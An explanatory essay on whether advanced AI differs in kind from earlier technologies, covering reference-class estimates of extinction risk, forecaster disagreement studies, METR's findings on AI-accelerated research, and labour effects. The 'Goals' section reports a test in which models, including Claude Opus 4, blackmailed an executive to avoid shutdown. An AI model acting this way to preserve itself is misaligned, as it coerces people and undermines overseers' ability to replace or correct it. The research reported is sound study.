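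The same difficulty arises within a single class. About half of all species of very large animals died out after humans arrived, which suggests an estimate of 50 percent if humans are the only relevant newcomer. But Freitas-Groff knows of no other great ape that has done anything similar, so he also divides by the eight great ape species and gets about 6 percent. Dividing by 450 primate species gives 0.1 percent. He leaves out species that evolved into other species when judging how rarely newcomers cause extinctions, and some of Alexander's examples may be such species.

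### Counting inventions

Threatening inventions are the reference class closest to Andreessen's. None has caused human extinction, but the estimated risk for this class is still above zero because a short run of safe outcomes can't rule extinction out.

To get a number, Freitas-Groff starts with a prior, a belief about the extinction rate before looking at the record. A Beta(a, b) prior works as if one had already seen *a* extinctions and *b* survivals. After *n* inventions and no extinctions, the estimate for the next invention is:

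a / (a + b + n)

He uses a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, which gives a probability of 0.5/(n + 1), where n is the number of past inventions that could have seemed to threaten extinction. He picks these out from a timeline and counts them in three ways. Counting each separately gives about 81 inventions and a probability of 0.6 percent. Grouping them into distinct categories gives about nine and a probability of 5 percent. The third count uses the share of today's emerging technologies that look threatening to infer how many past inventions would have, which gives seven and a probability of about 6.3 percent.

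Other priors give very different results. A uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every extinction rate as equally likely and gives 1/(n + 2). Someone who already thought that inventions very rarely cause extinction might use Beta(0.01, 0.99), which starts at 1 percent, compared with 50 percent for the other two priors.

| Prior | 7 inventions | 9 inventions | 81 inventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 6.25% | 5.0% | 0.6% |
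| Uniform | 11.1% | 9.1% | 1.2% |
| Beta(0.01, 0.99) | 0.13% | 0.10% | 0.01% |

Grouping the same 81 inventions into nine categories makes AI look eight times as dangerous, and switching from the first prior to the third makes it look fifty times safer. Freitas-Groff acknowledges that the results depend mostly on the prior. He suggests treating his figures for this class as roughly an upper bound, since they leave out other evidence, such as humanity's survival for hundreds of thousands of years.

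Even without a prior, the record can rule out high rates. If each invention carried a 20 percent risk, humanity would survive seven of them about 21 percent of the time, but 81 of them only about once in 70 million tries. A long enough list would therefore be strong evidence against a 20 percent risk from AI, if AI is typical of the list.

### What rival classes are good for

Freitas-Groff replies to the complaint about reference class tennis that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the spread of their estimates still indicates a reasonable range. His own range is from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. He concludes that the risk is not negligible, and that most of the classes don't support a probability of doom above one half. The range is a loose bound, since his individual estimates go as high as 67 percent and someone could always propose another class. His other reply, that comparing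 the classes shows what each side relies on, is more convincing. He finds that the more people rely on what humans did to other animals, the more they should worry.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, recommended in 2021 that people stop using the phrase "outside view". He had noticed people using it for trend lines, expert surveys, corrections for bias and the feeling that an idea is too weird. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. In the rest, he thought, people were relying on the credibility of experiments that had tested something else. He advised people to say what they were doing and, if they were using a reference class, to name it.

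Some readers thought this went too far. One said that people usually make clear which comparison they mean, and that saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view" would be enough. Another noted that even treating this year as similar to the last ten is a judgment call, so there may be no sharp distinction between a reference class and an analogy.

To follow Kokotajlo's advice, Andreessen would have to supply a count, which his essay lacks. The essay gives four examples and a link to an archive, which is closer to an analogy than to a count.

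### Whether base rates explain the disagreement

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 AI skeptics, mostly "superforecasters" with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, and 11 experts who were worried about AI. The two groups spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 reading, forecasting and arguing to find out why they disagreed. Over that time, the skeptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100 rose from 0.1 to 0.12 percent, and the worried experts' median fell from 25 to 20 percent.

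Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap, because each group could summarize the other's arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years do not seem to explain it either. One of the best questions they found that would be settled by 2030 was whether evaluators would discover dangerous abilities in AI systems, and learning the answer would be expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap.

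The groups' rival reference classes explain some of their disagreement. The skeptics tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. But neither group seems to have taken its forecast directly from a base rate. The worried group's 20 percent is about three times Freitas-Groff's mean for newly dominant species, and the skeptics' 0.12 percent is far below his mean for inventions. The comparison is rough, because he asked about extinction within fifty years of superhuman AI. Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the groups disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The worried group put more trust in theoretical arguments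 with many steps. A reader who commented on *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, pointed out that both groups recognized one of the worried side's important arguments, that base rates are harder to use for unprecedented events.

The skeptics' starting point mostly led them to expect the danger later. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the skeptics gave a 30 percent chance of very bad outcomes from AI, such as the loss of half the human population, and the worried group gave 40 percent. But the median skeptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median worried participant expected it in 2045. Many skeptics considered even their own low estimates for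 this century worryingly high, so their views don't support Andreessen's flat claim that AI will not destroy the world.

The study became a journal article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), at the end of 2025. That December, *Why They Disagree* (2025) reached a similar diagnosis from arguments that prominent guests had made about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast. It found that the two sides disagree more about causes, forecasts, and what intelligence and control are than about moral values. One podcast's guests are a narrow sample, but the finding fits the choice of reference classes, since people tend to compare AI with other inventions if they picture it as a tool and with species if they picture it as a rival.

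## Whether advanced AI differs in kind from earlier technologies

Critics who think AI is unlike earlier technologies can accept everything Andreessen says about the history of those technologies. Their argument runs:

1. Earlier technologies did not pursue goals, did not do general intellectual work, did not help to design their successors, and left people time to correct mistakes.
2. Those four features are a large part of why people survived them.
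3. AGI may differ on all four.
4. So the record of earlier technologies says little about AGI.

The argument needs the second premise, though critics usually leave it unstated. Every technology is new in some way, and a difference matters only if it removes something that kept people safe. Having time to fix dangers clearly kept people safe. New York's lighting companies buried their wires after the wires killed people, and carmakers made cars safer after decades of crashes.

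### The "category error"

Andreessen's main reply, in his essay published by a16z, is that AI has no goals "because it's not alive". He calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "profound category error", a mistake about what kind of thing AI is. He argues that billions of years of evolution primed animals to fight to survive, while AI is math and code that people build, own, use and control, and will no more come to life than a toaster will. He still held this view in August 2025, when he argued that AI is best understood as code, according to his firm's summary of *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (Andreessen and Ellis, 2025).

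Andreessen is right that AI did not inherit an animal's drive to survive, but it doesn't follow that AI has no goals. A homing torpedo isn't alive either, yet it steers toward a ship and turns when the ship turns, and it endangers the crew whether or not it wants anything. A machine can get goals from its training or its instructions, and most goals are easier to achieve if nobody switches the machine off.

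Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, replied a week later in *Contra Marc Andreessen on AI* (2023). He called it "obviously false" that builders always keep full control of what they make, and thought that Andreessen, as a hacker, should know better. The people who built the Chernobyl nuclear plant did not want it to melt down. One reader objected that meltdowns and viruses are physical processes that scientists can demonstrate, whereas people had only imagined a runaway AI. That was a fair complaint about the evidence in 2023, but Andreessen infers that people control AI from the fact that they built it and own it, and Chernobyl is enough to show that this does not follow.

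Some of the critics shared Andreessen's financial interest in AI. Point Nine, another venture capital firm investing in AI startups, agreed with everything he wrote about the benefits of AI but still published a rejoinder, *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*.

Andreessen also makes large claims for AI that fit poorly with his comparison of it to a toaster. He calls it possibly the most important thing civilization has ever created, on par with electricity and microchips and "probably beyond those", and thinks it will very likely become "the control layer for everything in the world". He told Fortune that it may be the most powerful technology ever invented, but is still only a "technical development". If AI will be as powerful as he says, people can learn less about it from earlier technologies such as the electric light.

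### Goals

The first premise is too strong, since torpedoes, thermostats and chess programs all pursue goals of a sort. Their designers fixed those goals in advance, along with a narrow range of ways to reach them. But AI agents take almost any goal that someone can put into words and choose their own steps toward it.

Nobody asked for some of those steps. In June 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, reported on an experiment with 16 models from several developers. The researchers gave each model control of an email account at a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of trials. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, and Anthropic knew of no such case in real use, so the figure is weak evidence of how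 often this would happen outside a test. The experiment does show that a program that isn't alive can act to prevent its own replacement.

### General intellectual work

In October 2026 OpenAI published more than 700 papers by an AI model, with solutions to hundreds of open problems in mathematics. AI also writes much of the software at the companies that build it. Anthropic said in May that Claude had written 80 percent of the code the company merged into its products and systems (Salvaggio 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). No earlier machine could do both kinds of work, and AI can also give legal and medical advice.

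AI is weaker where the task is unclear. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote in September 2026 that his team had tested AI agents on open-ended research and found limits in their creativity and judgment. He added that AI might soon overcome these limits, and his argument does not depend on them.

### Helping to design successors

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is intellectual work. A machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could therefore design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". People now call the process behind it recursive self-improvement.

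Computers have helped engineers design computer chips for decades, so this feature is also a matter of degree. The best evidence on the degree is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is an organization that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear specifications. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures:

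| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |
| Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR guesses that AI causes about 80 percent of the current acceleration. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

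Outsiders can't check much of this. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Salvaggio points out that the report appeared shortly before Anthropic's stock market listing, and describes METR as close to the industry it monitors. Bot Mutiny says METR took no payment from Anthropic, only free use of its models. The benchmark figures support some acceleration even on the least favorable analysis, but the 80 percent figure is a judgment that readers have to take on trust.

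Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress, which the company meets if it observes that AI has doubled the pace of progress or expects that it will. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, citing what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

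A doubling is not yet an explosion. Suppose one generation of AI takes 12 months to build, and each later generation takes *r* times as long as the one before. If *r* is less than 1, the time needed for all future generations adds up to:

12 / (1 − r) months

Suppose one generation of AI takes 12 months to develop, and each later generation takes *r* times as long as the one before. If *r* is 0.5, an unlimited number of generations would fit into 24 months, though in practice some resource would run out first. If *r* is 0.9, they would take ten years. But if AI cuts the time to 6 months only once, progress becomes twice as fast and doesn't keep accelerating. METR's estimate shows that the pace has risen, but not how much each improvement will speed up the next. Cotra's claim is also conditional. She writes that *if* the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence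 within a year.

Narayanan doubts that the gains from using AI in AI research will compound. He points to software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. He expects the same in AI research, because people will still do the hard-to-specify work between tasks. His comparison is also an outside view, and a better one than a comparison with radio, because it involves the same technology in similar work.

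Andreessen no longer seems to dispute that AI can improve itself. a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), a summary of his April interview with Latent Space, lists self-improvement among today's breakthroughs.

### Time to correct mistakes

The most careful defense of the comparison with electricity is *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), whose argument does not depend on past panics. It considers even electricity and the Internet "normal" technologies. It rejects treating AI as a separate species, whether the predicted outcome is utopia or disaster. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

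Their main argument is that technologies spread in steps, each of which takes time. Someone invents a method, companies build products with it, people start to use the products, and organizations eventually change how they work. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference illustrate the first three steps with language models, code editors built on them, and individuals making simple apps. The last step takes longest. Electricity did little for productivity until decades after factory owners could buy electric motors, because they first had to rebuild their factories and retrain their workers. If AI spreads at a similar pace, people will see many small failures before they depend on it for everything, and can fix them as they fixed the wires.

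Andreessen has moved toward this position. In the April interview he argued that utopians and doomers are both "too optimistic about the pace of change" because the reality of eight billion people is messy. In June he told CSIS that many of the biggest barriers to progress are institutional. He sees those barriers as a problem, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor see delay as also a source of safety.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on LessWrong, disputes the inference that AI is continuous with past technologies because its effects will arrive gradually. It grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are closer to right than wrong about whether the labor market will be unrecognizable by 2035. But it argues that AI may do more than any earlier technology to change what it means to be human, and that calling it a mere tool, controllable without technical breakthroughs, is "deeply wrong". Accepting that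 AI differs in kind does not commit anyone to pausing it, and the reply's policy conclusion is surprisingly close to Andreessen's. It argues that because AI is so unusual, the West must not slow its defenses while its adversaries speed up their attacks.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument from slow adoption gives good reason to expect slow change in the economy, but weaker reason to expect it inside an AI company such as Anthropic, which is where the critics are most worried. An AI company that uses AI for its own research invents the method, builds the product and is also the customer, so it does not have to wait for hospitals or factories to reorganize. METR found acceleration in this setting.

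Narayanan largely accepts this. He thinks people can keep control as long as they oversee the research process at enough points, but could lose it under "full RSI", a closed loop in which AI builds its own successor. He suggests regulating the closed loop directly. He also quotes OpenAI's statement that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today" and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe. So both sides agree that a closed loop would be a different kind of technology, but disagree about how likely it is and how large its effects would be.

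Outside checks on AI companies already lag behind the technology. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published the review on November 5, nearly four months later. That delay would hardly have mattered with cars, but it matters more if AI development is moving at double speed.

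Andreessen's essay also weakens the case for correction. He says only totalitarian measures could stop AI from spreading, because it is made of math and code and "will be everywhere". If so, people can't recall a faulty model the way a carmaker recalls a car.

### Predictions of something unlike anything else

Skeptics also respond to the four features in general terms, arguing that people often believe they live in unprecedented times. Schlott's *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary* (2026), written for the Cato Institute, restates this point, arguing that history is a helpful guide even when events feel unprecedented.

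Robin Hanson had given a more exact version of this answer 21 years earlier, in an exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky on a futurist mailing list. Yudkowsky had written that no past situation was similar enough to AI to permit an outside view of when AI would arrive. Hanson replied that one could collect all the cases in which someone predicted an event "so different from existing events that nothing else was similar to it" and treat them as a reference class. The share that came true would give a useful estimate of the chance that a new prediction of this kind would come true, even if one knew nothing else, and one could refine the estimate by considering other characteristics of the predictions.

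Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, answered that an outside view works when the class is obvious and someone can look up what happened the last dozen times. He asked why one should use the class of predictions of unprecedented events rather than predictions by people whose names end in N. Nobody keeps a list of predictions of unprecedented events, and whoever compiles one has to decide what counts and will tend to remember the failures or the successes depending on which conclusion they want.

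Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, said that one can do statistics on any data set, and that the inside view is so often bad that "even a crude outside view" is usually a big improvement. Simple linear models often beat expert intuition, although the world isn't linear. He also quoted the article under discussion, which warns that people tend to treat important decisions as unique even when they have information about similar ones.

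Hanson's proposal is reasonable, but neither man counted how often such predictions came true, as it requires. A low rate would also be less reassuring than it seems, because even a 2 percent chance of catastrophe is high. Hanson's method also groups together all claims that something is exceptional, whether or not the people who made them had evidence. Checking the four features one at a time is a better test than counting how often predictions about other things were wrong.

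Hanson's class would also include some of Andreessen's own predictions. He writes that if machines replaced all existing human labor, productivity would grow at a rate "far beyond any historical precedent".

### Jobs

Andreessen argues that people who say "this time is different" about a new technology are always wrong. His argument is strongest for jobs, because there he gives an economic reason. People who fear mass unemployment, he says, assume that the economy contains a fixed amount of work, which economists call the lump of labor fallacy. In his account, when machines raise productivity, prices fall and buyers spend the savings on other things. The businesses that supply those things then hire the workers whom machines displaced. Wages also rise, because workers produce more and employers compete for them.

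In *The death of humanity*, a commentary, the entrepreneur Messer (2026) applies the same argument to recent data. He cites Bureau of Labor Statistics figures that put American unemployment at 4.3 percent in May 2026 and 4.5 percent in August. He also cites a March 2026 paper by two Anthropic economists, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, who found no detectable overall rise in unemployment since ChatGPT appeared in 2022 among the workers most exposed to AI. A Danish study of 25,000 workers found no significant effect either. But in 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford found in payroll records that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen 13 percent relative to other workers, though economists dispute how much of the decline was due to AI.

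So far, Andreessen's prediction has held up for the workforce as a whole. But his mechanism works only if displaced workers can do the new jobs better or more cheaply than machines can. If AI can do any new job as well for $2 an hour, employers have little reason to pay a person more. A shortage of computing power could still raise the price of AI and leave people plenty of work. Andreessen says that if AI could replace all human labor, entrepreneurs would employ "as many people and AI as they could", but he does not explain why they would still want the people.

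Messer notes that the car industry ended up employing more Americans than the horse economy it replaced. But the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in the 1910s to about 3 million by 1960. People found new work because they could do things that cars couldn't, while there was little a horse could do that a car couldn't. Employment data from 2026 can't show whether AGI would leave people in the position of those workers or of the horses, because AI does not yet do everything that people do.

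Messer also accuses "doomers" of changing their argument in late 2023 from fears about jobs to fears about extinction. But Andreessen had already described killer AI as the "first and original" fear in his June 2023 essay.

### The forecasters' own record

An alternative to comparing AI with other technologies is to check whose predictions about AI have been right, as Bregman does with two people. Ed Zitron, a skeptic, declared in 2024 that generative AI had peaked. The engineer Dan Luu checked 26 of Zitron's predictions and found all but one wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo, who is alarmed about AI, correctly predicted in 2021 that by 2026 AI agents would browse the web and do tasks on their own, and that hundreds of millions of people would talk to chatbots. Kokotajlo is also the lead author of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and kills most of humanity in 2030. Bregman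 says the world is now five months ahead of that scenario, citing METR's report and Anthropic's figures on its own research tasks, of which AI led 1 percent in March 2026 and 26 percent in August.

Two people chosen after the results are known are a poor sample. The forecasts have also changed more than Bregman's account suggests. According to Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026), *AI 2027* pushed back its dates during 2025 for AI that outperforms top human experts, then moved them earlier again, to between September 2027 and September 2028, largely because of METR's finding.

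The Forecasting Research Institute has a better sample, because it recorded the forecasts in advance. In 2022 it ran a tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, and in 2025 it checked the questions that had come due. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of about 10 percent, and the AI experts about 25 percent. Both groups also overestimated progress in climate technology, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology.

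This record counts against the view that AI would stall, which Andreessen never held. Bregman grants that the alarmed forecasters have been right about capabilities. The institute found no clear relationship between its forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions and their estimates of the long-run risk of extinction.

Being right about capabilities matters somewhat, because powerful AI has to exist before it can cause a catastrophe. Suppose someone puts the chance of AGI by 2035 at 30 percent and the chance that it would be catastrophic, if it comes, at 5 percent, for an overall risk of 1.5 percent. If they raise the first figure to 80 percent because of the forecasters' record, the risk rises to 4 percent. For the risk to go much higher, they would have to raise the 5 percent, and they can't work out that figure from forecasts of test scores or chatbot users.
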